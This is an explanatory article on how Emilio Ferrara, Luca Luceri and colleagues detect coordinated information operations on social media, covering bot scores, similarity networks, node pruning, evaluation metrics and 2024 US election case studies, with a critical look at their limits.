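# Emilio Ferrara and Luca Luceri on Detecting Coordinated Information Operations

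## Why look for coordinated groups instead of individual bots?

An information operation (IO) is an organized, deceptive effort to sway public debate for a strategic goal. States have run such operations on social media through accounts that pose as ordinary citizens, political commentators or local news outlets. The best-known case is that of Russia's Internet Research Agency around the 2016 US election. According to *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026), Twitter (now X) later identified 3,841 accounts affiliated with the agency. Detection research tries to identify such accounts from their public activity.

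Emilio Ferrara and Luca Luceri, both of the University of Southern California, came to the problem from studying fake accounts. Ferrara co-wrote some of the most cited work on social bots, accounts run wholly or mostly by software. Luceri has studied both bots and the human-run Russian "trolls" of 2016. He also co-leads a project to identify influence campaigns, funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, as Chan reports in *Detecting Influence Campaigns on X with AI and Network Science*. DARPA also partly funded the pair's best-known paper on the subject, *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*. In it, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike, and don't give any account a bot score.

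### How a detector scores one account

Ferrara helped build BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, which became the standard tool for judging accounts one at a time. *BotOrNot* (2016) describes how the system turns an account into more than 1,000 numbers, or features. Some features describe the profile, such as its language and creation date. Others describe the account's contacts, its retweets and mentions, the timing of its posts and the wording of its text. The developers trained the system on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts that people had checked by hand.

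The classifier is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree runs the features through a series of yes-or-no tests and votes "bot" or "human". The bot score is the share of trees that vote "bot". In *Social Bots*, a chapter that Ferrara co-wrote, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) warn that this score is not a probability. A score of 0.7 means that seven trees in ten voted "bot", not that 70% of accounts with that score are automated. So many users read the score as a probability that the developers switched the display to a scale from zero to five.

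Classifying an account as a bot also requires choosing a cutoff score. Earlier studies mostly used 0.5. In *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019), Luceri, Ferrara and two colleagues used 0.3 because the tool's makers had recalibrated it and because bots had become more sophisticated. They classified 21.1% of the accounts in their data on the 2018 US midterm elections as bots. A different cutoff would have given a different figure, so a reported share of bots in a debate depends partly on the cutoff.

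A bigger problem is that the classifier recognizes only the kinds of bot in its training data. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) reproduces an outside test in which Botometer's second version recognized 97% of one set of fake followers but under 3% of the accounts from a botnet nicknamed the Bursty Bots. Later versions did better on some hard cases, and Ferrara judged the approach scientifically valid, with accuracy above 80% on almost all tasks.

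In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots and did not find a single social bot among them. Part of their disagreement with Ferrara comes from definitions. Gallwitz and Kreil mean automated accounts that malicious actors run to manipulate opinion, while Ferrara counts any account controlled by software, whatever its purpose. But definitions are unlikely to explain all of it, and Gallwitz and Kreil describe real people who were misclassified as bots.

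Even a perfect bot detector would miss much of an information operation, because many of the accounts are run by people. Others are hybrids that combine automation with human control. *Social Bots: Human-Like by Means of Human Control?* (2017) describes an experiment in which bots under partial human control were tested with BotOrNot. No individual account scored high enough to be identified as a bot. The wording and profiles contained some hints, but the experimenters could see them only because they already knew which accounts belonged together.

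Some coordination is visible only when accounts are compared. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) gives an example involving Twitter handles, the changeable names that follow the @ sign. One user changing handle is unremarkable, but in March 2017, 23 different accounts took the same handle within five days, two years after it had made the news for an offensive tweet at President Obama. *TeleTwin* (2026) says the field turned from single accounts to coordination because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with human-run ones.

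### Automated, coordinated, inauthentic, state-backed

Discussions of "bots" tend to conflate four properties. An account is automated if software runs it. Accounts are coordinated if they align their actions with one another. They are inauthentic if they mislead others about who they are or how popular their content is. They are state-backed if a government pays for or directs them. Any of these properties can occur without the others.

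| Case | Automated | Coordinated | Inauthentic | State-backed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone spam bot | Yes | No | Yes, if it poses as a person | No |
| A fan club that posts together | No | Yes | No | No |
| A paid troll team | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Only if a government pays |
| An openly affiliated media network | Often | Yes | No, as long as it discloses the link | Sometimes |

Only the troll team fits the usual picture of an information operation, but a bot detector would probably miss it. Such a detector is built to catch the spam bot, which nobody would call a campaign.

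Platforms use the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for accounts that act together while misleading others. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, separate coordination from inauthenticity, since activists can coordinate honestly and a single fake account can deceive people on its own. Whether a media network is deceptive depends on what it discloses, and coordination detection flagged a network of this sort in 2024. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, treat disclosure as a separate question from coordination or fake identity. On their account, an overt news bot is harmless in this respect because its readers can tell what it is. Anonymity alone isn't deceptive either. A dissident under a repressive government may have to hide their name, which becomes deceptive only if they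 pretend to be somebody else.

Measurements support treating automation and coordination as separate, though studies disagree about how separate they are. In the UK election data, Nizzoli and colleagues found almost no relation between how coordinated accounts were and their Botometer scores. Pacheco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts were more likely than others to have high scores, but in two of the three case studies where they could check, most coordinated accounts had low, human-like scores. Any errors in Botometer's scores would affect both results.

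### The independence premise

Coordination detection rests on the assumption that ordinary people act more or less independently, so two of them will rarely behave in very similar ways. Pacheco and colleagues describe this approach as treating "a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination". They turned it into a general method, and most later work, including Luceri and Ferrara's, follows its outline.

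In one case study, the researchers analyzed tweets from 11,669 accounts about the White Helmets, a volunteer organization in the Syrian civil war that disinformation campaigns had targeted. They compared the accounts using a behavioral trace, which is a recorded type of action, in this case the list of tweets each account had retweeted. They gave popular tweets less weight because thousands of strangers may retweet the same viral post, while unrelated accounts are less likely to share the same obscure ones. They then scored the similarity of every pair of lists from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same retweet profile). The result is a similarity network, a graph whose nodes are accounts and whose edges connect similar accounts, weighted by how similar they are.

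Almost every account in such a network slightly resembles some other account, so the team used edge filtering to keep only the strongest 0.5% of edges. They treated each cluster that remained connected as a suspected group. Two of the clusters stood out, one retweeting messages in favor of the White Helmets and the other retweeting messages against them. The researchers chose a strict cutoff because they had no list of known coordinated accounts to check against, and they preferred to miss some coordinated accounts rather than accuse innocent ones.

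Nizzoli and colleagues objected to the fixed cutoff. They built a similar network from the 10,782 accounts that retweeted most in the month before the 2019 UK election. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, only six edges remained. Their own method first kept the edges that stood out statistically, whatever their weight, and then raised the threshold step by step to see which communities held together. The tightest ones were small groups of activists and political antagonists. Two of these look more like domestic campaigns than foreign operations. One campaigned for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose, and the other opposed a tax measure called the loan charge.

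The premise is therefore a rule of thumb with known exceptions. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) note in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* that people also act in sync because they follow the same trending topic, keep similar hours or post a lot. To measure how often the rule fails, researchers needed accounts already identified as part of an operation.

### Twitter's archive and the control accounts

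In 2018, Twitter began publishing data on state-linked information operations that it had removed. According to Luceri and colleagues, the archive grew to more than 141 datasets from 21 countries and included every tweet that each account had posted since its creation. The accounts in the archive are the IO drivers, meaning those that Twitter identified as taking part in running an information operation.

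Testing a detector requires ordinary accounts as well as drivers, to check how often it flags ordinary users by mistake. Alexander Nwala, Alessandro Flammini and Filippo Menczer had gathered such control accounts. They collected the hashtags that the drivers used, searched Twitter for other users who posted with those hashtags at the same time, and saved up to 100 tweets from each. Luceri and colleagues combined these accounts with drivers from six groups of operations, with Egypt and the United Arab Emirates counted as one group and China, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Venezuela as the others. The combined dataset had roughly 9,700 drivers with about 49 million tweets, and 159,000 control accounts with about 13 million.

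Seckin, Pote and colleagues, including Luceri, later assembled a larger collection in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), matching 26 campaigns attributed to 16 state actors with 303,000 control accounts and over 13 million control posts. It has become the common benchmark and is unlikely to be replaced. Pote, Flammini and Menczer note in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) that Twitter no longer offers the original archive, and X now charges so much for data access that few researchers can collect more.

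Seckin and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the collection. If a driver used the hashtag #crypto, the matched control accounts may include some that belong to a cryptocurrency spammer. Those accounts are coordinated, but a detector that finds them is penalized for a false positive. The data also include a driver's whole history, sometimes many years of it, but only up to 100 posts from a control account on the days that matched. Two drivers therefore have far more chances to overlap than two control accounts do, and this alone could explain some of the difference in similarity between the groups.

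Every test result on these data measures agreement with Twitter's judgment. Twitter never disclosed exactly how it decided that an account belonged to an operation, and Luceri and colleagues call the process opaque. The control accounts may include drivers that Twitter missed, and some accounts it removed may have been innocent. Nobody outside the company can check whether its staff found drivers partly by looking for accounts that acted alike. If they did, a similarity detector would score well for repeating their procedure, and its score would be little evidence of how well it finds operations whose accounts avoid acting alike.

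### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Four numbers measure that agreement, and one toy example illustrates them all. A detector gives a suspicion score to each of ten accounts, four of them IO drivers and six control accounts. The drivers get 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the control accounts get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the analyst flags every account above 0.6, that flags three accounts, two of them drivers.

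- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are drivers: 2 of 3, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of drivers that the detector flags: 2 of 4, or 0.50.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50), or 0.57. It stays low if either one is low.
- AUC is the probability that a random driver gets a higher score than a random control account. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the driver comes out ahead in 21, so the AUC is 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5.

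AUC needs no cutoff, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. Early versions of Botometer reached 0.90 to 0.94 on the corresponding task of telling bots from humans. But AUC can be high even for a detector that would be useless in practice. Suppose we keep the four drivers but replace the six control accounts with 600 that have the same spread of scores. The AUC is still 0.875 and recall is still 0.50, but the analyst now flags 100 innocent accounts along with the two drivers, and precision falls to 0.02.

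The real data vary about as much. In the version of the 26 campaigns that Pote and colleagues used, the Egypt and UAE set has 224 drivers and 242 control accounts, so flagging accounts at random would give a precision of 0.48. One of the Russian sets has 20 drivers and 25,550 control accounts, so fewer than one in a thousand randomly flagged accounts would be drivers.

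## How does the 2024 method find coordinated accounts, and how well did it work?

Labeled drivers and control accounts let researchers measure how often coordination detection is correct. Luceri and colleagues found that the usual technique, edge filtering, showed promise on some operations but was not consistently accurate across all of them, so they combined five behavioral traces instead of relying on one. They also judged each account by how many well-connected accounts it resembled, whereas edge filtering looks for at least one very close match.

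### From shared links to a similarity network

All five traces record ways of sharing or repeating content. The table's last column gives the settings earlier studies used to decide when a match was suspicious.

| Trace | What two accounts have in common | Earlier setting |
|---|---|---|
| Co-retweet | Retweets of the same posts | Top 0.5% of similarities |
| Co-URL | Links to the same web addresses | Top 0.5% of similarities |
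| Hashtag sequence | The same hashtags in the same order | At least five hashtags |
| Fast retweet | Very quick retweets of the same users | Within 10 seconds |
| Text similarity | Tweets with nearly the same wording | Cosine similarity of 0.7 |

The method starts from a large table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as a link or a retweeted post. Each cell holds the number of times the account shared the item. Two near copies of a tweet are not the same item, so for text the method compares numerical vectors that represent the wording.

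Raw counts would make popular items look like evidence of coordination. TF-IDF weighting, a technique from document search, corrects for this by giving rare items more weight. If there are N accounts and n(i) of them shared item i, the weight of that item for account a is, in the standard form:

w(a, i) = count(a, i) × ln(N / n(i))

Among 1,000 accounts, a link that only 4 of them shared has a weight of ln 250, or 5.52. A link that 500 shared has a weight of ln 2, or 0.69.

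Cosine similarity then compares the rows of two accounts, a and b:

sim(a, b) = Σ w(a, i) × w(b, i) / [√Σ w(a, i)² × √Σ w(b, i)²]

The top of the fraction grows with every item both accounts shared. The bottom adjusts for how much each account shared in total, so an account that shares a lot doesn't look very similar to every other account.

Suppose two accounts both shared the rare link, and each also shared a different popular link. Their similarity is 5.52² / (5.52² + 0.69²), or about 0.98. If they instead both shared the same popular link and each shared a different rare one, their similarity is 0.69² / (5.52² + 0.69²), or about 0.02. Without the weighting, both pairs would score 0.50.

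Doing this for every pair of accounts on every trace produces five similarity networks.

### Edge filtering against node pruning

Luceri and colleagues argue that edge filtering misses accounts driving an operation if they are slightly similar to many others but not very similar to any. They instead propose node pruning, which removes accounts with low centrality.

They measure centrality with eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for an account whose neighbors also have high scores. The score x(a) satisfies

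λ × x(a) = the sum of x(b) over all neighbors b of a

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of connections. A computer can find the scores by repetition. It gives every account a score of 1, replaces each score with the sum of the neighbors' scores, and repeats until the proportions settle.

For example, in a network of six accounts, four might all resemble one another, with a similarity of 0.3 for each pair. The other two resemble only each other, with a similarity of 0.9. An edge filter at 0.5 keeps the last two accounts and removes the first four.

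Node pruning does the opposite. Each of the four accounts has three neighbors, so its score triples every round, from 1 to 3, 9 and 27, and reaches 59,049 after ten rounds. The pair's scores stay at 1, so their centrality is effectively zero once the computer rescales the scores.

This calculation ignores edge weights, as the best version of the method does. If it used them, the two groups would tie, because three neighbors at 0.3 add up to the same total as one at 0.9. Luceri and colleagues tried weighted centrality, but it did not improve the results.

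The better answer depends on how operations behave. Two accounts with a similarity of 0.9 may belong to one enthusiast. A group of accounts with many weak similarities may be a team working from the same instructions or many people who follow the same news.

The example also shows that an analyst looking for more than one campaign could miss the smaller ones. Suppose the network contains a campaign of 50 accounts that all resemble one another and a group of 51 other accounts that all resemble one another, with no edges between the two groups. The larger group gets all the centrality, so every account in the campaign scores zero. This would happen even if the 51 accounts were just fans of the same singer. In real networks, some ordinary accounts usually connect the groups, which raises the smaller campaign's scores above zero but can still leave them very low. An analyst can avoid the zero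 scores by scoring each disconnected part of the network separately.

### The fused network

A method that looks for a single trace, such as co-retweeting, misses operations that don't leave it. Luceri told Chan that campaigns in Cuba and Venezuela used co-retweeting heavily, while Russian ones used it less. Even within one country's operations, the groups of drivers found through different traces hardly overlapped.

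The researchers built a fused network, which joins two accounts if any of the five networks joins them. An account can then be central because it shares the same links as some accounts and copies the wording of others.

Later benchmarking supports using several traces. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2026), Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues tested a range of other detectors on 26 labeled campaigns. Detectors that used only one kind of action had scores that varied widely from campaign to campaign. For example, one that counted shared retweets failed on the Iranian campaigns.

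But they also point out a weakness of linking accounts that share any one trace. Drivers can perform many irrelevant actions, such as retweeting random posts, which link them to random users. In a fused network, those links count as much as links from the campaign, making the real group harder to see. Iannucci and colleagues keep the traces in separate layers for this reason.

### Results without training on labels

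The tests covered the drivers and control accounts from all six country groups. With the settings from earlier studies, edge filtering reached an AUC of 0.47 to 0.61, depending on the trace, so it did slightly worse than guessing (0.5) on at least one trace. After Luceri and colleagues tuned the settings, the range rose to between 0.52 and 0.72. The earlier settings were stricter than the tuned ones for every trace except text.

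Across campaigns and traces, node pruning raised precision by an average of 0.42 over edge filtering, with about the same recall. F1 rose by 0.17 and AUC by 0.11.

Precision rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 42 percentage points. Chan's article reports this as "42% higher precision", and it is also described as a 42% improvement in the paper's conclusion, but the relative increase could be much larger. A rise from 0.40 to 0.82, for example, would more than double precision.

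With node pruning, the fused network reached an average AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76. The table compares its AUC with the AUCs of the two strongest single traces and gives the share of drivers that appear in the fused network.

| Operations from | Co-retweet AUC | Co-URL AUC | Fused AUC | Drivers in fused network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Russia | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 97% |
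| Venezuela | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 96% |
| China | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 84% |
| Iran | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 87% |
| Egypt and UAE | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 96% |

Luceri and colleagues say that fusion makes accuracy consistent across campaigns, though it doesn't improve the score for every one. The AUC figures only weakly support this claim. Co-retweet and co-URL each average about 0.82, almost the same as the fused network. The fused network beats every individual trace only for Cuba, and its worst score (0.70, for Egypt and the UAE) is slightly lower than co-retweet's worst.

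The clearer benefit is coverage. The fused network contains 84% to 97% of the drivers, depending on the country. Coverage by single traces varies much more. Co-URL includes 94% of the Russian drivers but 44% of the Cuban ones, and fast retweet includes only 11% of the drivers from Egypt and the UAE. This matters because an analyst facing an unknown campaign can't tell in advance which trace will work. To detect the drivers, though, the method still has to rank them above the ordinary accounts that are also in the network. It did this rather badly for Egypt and the UAE, even though the network contained nearly all of their drivers.

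When no labeled data is available, Luceri and colleagues recommend a strict centrality cutoff of 0.01. In their experiments, this gave a precision above 99% and an average AUC above 0.70. When a detector only sorts accounts into flagged and unflagged, its AUC is the average of the share of drivers it flags and the share of control accounts it doesn't flag. If the method flags almost no control accounts at this cutoff, an AUC of 0.70 means that it flags about 40% of the drivers, so it probably misses more than half of them.

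The cutoff may not work on other data either. Software commonly scales eigenvector centrality so that the squares of all the scores add up to 1. If 100 accounts are equally central, each scores 0.1 and passes the 0.01 cutoff, but if 40,000 are, each scores 0.005 and none passes, however coordinated they are. *Unveiling Behavioral Differences in Bilingual Information Operations* (2025) nevertheless applied the same cutoff to a fused network of English and Spanish tweets, built from a different set of traces. That study had no labels, so its results show how neatly the accounts clustered but not how many were really drivers.

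### The supervised version

If some drivers are already known, a classifier can learn to recognize drivers by their position in the network. The researchers first turned each account's position into a vector of 128 numbers with node2vec, an algorithm that takes random walks through a network. It made 16 walks of 16 steps from each account, moving from neighbor to neighbor. It then gave similar vectors to accounts that often appeared near each other on these walks. The researchers trained a random forest, the same kind of classifier that Botometer uses, to distinguish the vectors of drivers from those of control accounts.

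Luceri and colleagues gave it three tasks:

- **Find the drivers within each country's data.** The researchers divided the accounts into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. With the fused network, the average precision was 0.96, F1 was 0.82 and AUC was 0.94.
- **Find the drivers when all the countries share one network.** This is closer to what a platform faces, since several operations can run at once among ordinary users. Precision was 0.95, recall 0.70, F1 0.78 and AUC 0.92.
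- **Find later drivers from earlier ones.** The classifier trained on accounts active up to a certain year and then had to identify the drivers of the following years. Results improved as the training data grew. By 2017, precision was nearly perfect and F1 was above 0.70, although many drivers only became active in 2018 and 2019.

Removing any one trace from the fused network could lower the accuracy. Co-retweet mattered most and fast retweet least.

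These scores are much higher than those from node pruning, but the first two tasks are easier in one respect, because the test accounts come from the same operations as the training accounts and the random walks connect them. High scores on these tasks therefore show that the classifier can find the remaining members of an operation after training on most of them. That would help a platform that has uncovered part of a campaign, but it doesn't show that the classifier can spot a campaign nobody has seen.

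The paper describes the third task as forecasting, but the classifier can recognize new drivers only after they start sharing things and behave like earlier drivers. An account that has done nothing has no edges to classify it by.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The researchers used the labels to choose settings. They tuned the edge filter to get the best AUC, and in the comparison with node pruning they gave both methods their best thresholds. That makes the comparison fair, but someone investigating an unknown campaign has no labels to tune with and should expect lower scores than the paper reports.

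A more serious problem is that drivers have much longer tweet histories than control accounts. In the paper's data on China, the average driver has about 2,660 tweets and the average control account has 46. In the Cuban data, the averages are about 9,550 and 45.

Suppose nobody coordinates, and each tweet contains one link picked at random from 100,000 equally popular ones. Two accounts with 46 tweets each would have about a 2% chance of having any link in common. Two accounts with 2,660 tweets each would have about 70 links in common on average, so an edge would almost certainly connect them in the network. The accounts with long histories would end up in the center of the network, and node pruning would identify them very accurately even though they weren't coordinating, only because researchers had collected more of their tweets.

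The calculation doesn't show that the published results are an artifact, because real links aren't equally popular and real drivers do coordinate. But it does suggest that node pruning is more vulnerable to the problem than edge filtering. Cosine similarity adjusts for the length of an account's history. Edge filtering uses that adjustment, but unweighted centrality ignores it by counting an edge of 0.03 as much as one of 0.9. The supervised version may have the same weakness, since it learns from the same network. Luceri and colleagues did not report a test in which drivers and control accounts had histories of equal length. Seckin and colleagues suggest reducing the bias by comparing only drivers and control accounts that were active at matching times.

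In 2026, Pote and colleagues retested node pruning on 26 campaigns and found centrality "a weak indicator of coordination". At least 60% of all possible pairs in each fused network had an edge. Because most accounts were at least slightly similar to most others, being well connected did little to distinguish the coordinated ones.

Precision would also be lower outside the test data, where drivers are rarer. If all the drivers and control accounts took part in the second task, a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70 mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the control accounts. With the same error rates, in a set of a million accounts that included 1,000 drivers, it would correctly flag 700 drivers and wrongly flag more than 2,000 other accounts.

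Luceri and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They write that the control accounts may differ from the drivers in how often they post or use certain keywords, and that they may form separate networks partly for that reason, not just because they are innocent. They also note that their five traces don't cover every way of coordinating.

They consider wrongly flagging an ordinary user the worse mistake, since a platform might suspend that person's account. But drivers the model misses can go on spreading misleading stories or scams. They advise interpreting the results with care and using the model as one tool among several.

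## When does similar behavior show that a hidden campaign exists?

An analyst looking for an unknown campaign has no list of drivers to check the results against. Ferrara, Luceri and their colleagues had no such list when they applied the method to the 2024 US presidential election.

### Thirty-four accounts on X

Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, collected 17.8 million election tweets that 2.7 million accounts posted between May and July 2024. They used a single trace, link sharing, and built a similarity network of about 2,000 accounts from May's tweets. They then kept the accounts above the 99th percentile of eigenvector centrality, which left 34. (One percent of 2,000 is only 20, so they probably calculated the percentile over more accounts than that.)

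A percentile cutoff always flags the most central accounts, so it would have flagged some in May even if nobody had run a campaign. The precision above 99% that Luceri and colleagues reported doesn't apply here, because they got it with a fixed cutoff on labeled data. The case against the 34 accounts therefore rests on what the researchers found when they examined them.

Fifteen accounts in the group had the same line in their biographies: "Are you tired of fake news? clik on the link below". Two had identical profile and cover images. The group promoted six supposed news sites, four of which were clones with the same articles and the logo of the same YouTube channel. Three accounts separately posted the same picture, which had been on Reddit four years earlier.

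The accounts' promotion of the same sites doesn't corroborate coordination, since the method selected accounts for sharing the same links. Several also listed the same pro-Trump hashtags in the same order, but unrelated supporters might do that too, and Minici and colleagues don't report how often other profiles looked alike. However, fifteen strangers are very unlikely to misspell "click" in the same sentence, and ordinary publishers rarely run four copies of one site under different names. Together, these details make a strong case for a coordinated and deceptive operation, but they don't show who ran it. Nothing in the study ties the accounts to a government, and someone trying to earn money from clicks could have left the same traces.

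By 25 October 2024, X had suspended eight of the 34 accounts and restricted two, according to the main text, though the appendix lists ten as suspended. These actions provide little evidence for or against a hidden campaign, because X may suspend an account for ordinary spam or leave a deceptive one active.

Adding accounts that behaved very similarly in June and July brought the group to 40. By 1 July, more than 500 accounts had shared the suspicious sites, averaging 5,600 tweets a day before activity fell to about 1,000. Minici and colleagues interpret this as the campaign gaining traction among other users. But that average is roughly 11 tweets a day per account, which is a lot for ordinary readers passing on an article, so some of the 500 may also have belonged to the operation.

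### Russian media on Telegram

In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) extended the search to Facebook and Telegram, using data from May and June. They also replaced the fixed percentile with a rule based on density, the share of possible edges that a group has. Four accounts can form six pairs, so a group of four with three edges has a density of 0.5.

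The researchers tried many combinations of two cutoffs, one for edge similarity and one for account centrality. For each combination, they removed everything below the cutoffs, measured the density of each remaining connected group, and noted the lowest value. They looked for the point where this lowest density jumped. On Telegram, it rose from 0.18 to 0.87 with both cutoffs at the 99th percentile. On Facebook, cutoffs at about the middle of each range were enough to reach 0.90.

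On the 26 labeled campaigns, this method had a precision above 0.9 but a recall of about 0.1, so it missed roughly nine drivers in ten. Cinus and colleagues accepted the low recall to flag fewer innocent accounts.

The method flagged 33 Telegram channels for sharing the same links. The two sites they shared most were Ruptly and RT, both Russian state media. When the researchers combined the results from all three platforms, the coordinated accounts made up 1% of the Telegram channels but posted nearly half of all the links to Russian state-affiliated sites. Almost all of those links, 2,117 of 2,136, went to Ruptly. None of the accounts was connected to a media organization.

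These figures show that a few channels did much of the promotion, but not that Russia directed them. Many of the channels also posted about vaccines, 5G and other conspiracy topics, and people with those interests may share Russian state media because they like it. Cinus and colleagues refer only to "potential foreign interference".

Their findings on X are weaker. The 19 accounts flagged there for link sharing posted 880 links to Fox News and no more than 13 to any other site. Many had similar profiles that mentioned religious and conservative values. A group of religious conservatives who read Fox News every day would look much the same.

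### The Young Turks

Cinus and colleagues also searched each platform for accounts that posted nearly the same text. On Facebook, this flagged 16 accounts, all associated with The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network.

The detector correctly identified these accounts as coordinated. Pages in one network can be expected to post the same material. But coordination is only one property of a covert state campaign, and the researchers found no sign of the others. They reported no hidden affiliation, and they found nothing misleading, conspiratorial or inflammatory in the posts apart from one news item quoting a Republican's accusation against Biden.

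They nevertheless counted the 16 accounts among the 25 Facebook accounts engaged in "coordinated inauthentic activity". The median post by a coordinated Facebook account received 317 likes, comments and shares, compared with 89 for other accounts. Since 16 of the 25 belonged to a professional media network with its own audience, the difference may have little to do with manipulation.

On Telegram, median engagement was 297 for coordinated channels, while more than half of the posts by other channels got no engagement. The Telegram engagement figure includes views, so it partly reflects how many subscribers a channel has. On X, median engagement was similar for coordinated and other accounts. Cinus and colleagues suggest that coordinated accounts may also have raised their own engagement by interacting with one another.

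The study ends by calling for regulation that extends beyond individual platforms. The argument for joint investigation is good, since the largest connected group contained both X accounts and Telegram channels, and neither company could have seen all of it. But a law that required platforms to remove coordinated accounts would also apply to The Young Turks. Such a law would have to depend on evidence of deception, which similarity scores don't provide.

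### What happens when drivers are rare

A detector that does very well on labeled data can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags elsewhere. Luceri and colleagues' supervised classifier had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70, and it wrongly flagged about 356 of 158,822 control accounts, or 0.22%.

That error rate is very low, but it applies to every ordinary account. The table shows what it would mean in a set of a million accounts.

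| Drivers among a million accounts | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,219 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 2,239 | 24% |
| 100 | 70 | 2,241 | 3% |

The calculation assumes that every account in the 2024 data took part in the test and that the error rates stay the same on new data. The second assumption is probably optimistic, because a real platform has fan clubs, newsrooms and spammers that also behave alike. An analyst can improve the odds by starting with a smaller set of accounts already under suspicion.

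A stricter detector may not solve the problem. Cinus and colleagues reported a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1. If those figures hold for the 26 campaigns taken together, the same reasoning implies that in a million accounts, including 1,000 drivers, the detector would flag about 100 of the drivers and over 600 other accounts.

### Do states coordinate with one another?

A dispute about cooperation between governments shows why researchers need ordinary accounts for comparison. In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied 84,262 accounts from Twitter's archive. They counted how often accounts backed by one state retweeted, mentioned, quoted or replied to accounts backed by another, and concluded that thirteen states had interacted intentionally and strategically. Their two main examples were Cuba with Venezuela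 and Russia with Iran.

But they had assumed that any interaction between two state-backed accounts was coordinated. Such interactions were also rare. Cuban accounts made 6,649 in 4.8 million tweets, or about one per 700 tweets. Accounts that support allied governments and discuss the same news might well retweet each other that often without coordinating.

Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, whose authors include Ferrara and Luceri, checked whether drivers from different states were more connected than ordinary accounts discussing the same topics. They used five similarity traces along with retweets and replies. For the last two, they gave each account i a suspiciousness score toward each foreign state c:

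score(i, c) = [S(i, c) / S(i)] × [S(i, c) / P(c)]

Here S(i, c) is the number of times the account retweeted (or replied to) accounts from that state, S(i) is its total number of retweets (or replies), and P(c) is the number of original posts from that state. If 5 of an account's 10 retweets are of a campaign with 50 original posts, the account scores 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. If 5 of its 1,000 retweets are of a campaign with 5,000 original posts, it scores 0.000005.

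The researchers then compared drivers and control accounts with a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether the drivers' scores tend to be higher. AUC measures the same tendency. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two groups didn't really differ. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05.

In 197 comparisons, Pantè and colleagues found no statistical evidence of coordination between states. The drivers scored higher than the control accounts in only nine comparisons, and the lowest p-value among those was 0.39. None of the nine paired Cuba with Venezuela or Russia with Iran.

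This removes most of the support for the original claim, but it doesn't prove that states never cooperate. Six of the thirteen states, including Turkey, Serbia and Saudi Arabia, were not in the data with control accounts. The test also compares whole groups, so it could miss a few accounts working together across a border.

Drivers scored higher than control accounts in only nine of 197 comparisons. If the two groups behaved the same, drivers should have scored higher in about half. The control accounts may have been unusually well connected, which would make real cooperation harder to detect. Pantè and colleagues acknowledge that choosing control accounts by hashtag can capture conversations that are broader or narrower than the operation's own.

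### How much similarity chance produces

Researchers can also calculate a baseline with a null model, a statistical description of how much similarity to expect from accounts that act independently. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues, including Luceri (2026), build one by randomizing who shared what, while keeping the number of times each account shared something and the number of times each link, hashtag or post was shared. If two accounts are much more similar in the real data than in the randomized versions, then activity and popularity alone are unlikely to explain it.

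They found that cosine similarity corrects for activity much less than its formula suggests. In data on a Cuban operation, two accounts that had each used ten hashtags typically had a similarity of about 0.2 by chance. With 500 hashtags each, it was more than 0.9. Two pairs of accounts in these data both had a similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed similarity cutoff would treat them the same. For the less active pair, the p-value was below 0.01, which means that such a high similarity would be unlikely by chance. For the more active pair it was above 0.9, which means that they were less alike than most such pairs would be by chance.

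Even with this correction, the best version had an average AUC of only about 0.75 across nine campaigns. Versions that ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality scored 0.98 on the Cuban campaign but 0.22 on one of the Iranian ones, where they ranked most control accounts above the drivers. The null model also doesn't account for shared interests, so two fans of the same politician can still look suspicious.

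### When a group is too small or too faint to find

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* takes up the same problem with timing. Iannucci and colleagues look at pairs of accounts that acted on the same item, such as a hashtag, and measure how soon one acted after the other. They then randomize the times and count how often chance produces gaps as short as the real ones. This gives a p-value for each pair, which they turn into a score:

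score = −ln(p) − 1

Independent pairs score zero on average, while a pair with a p-value of 0.05 scores about 2. A coordinated group's signal strength is the average score of the pairs within it.

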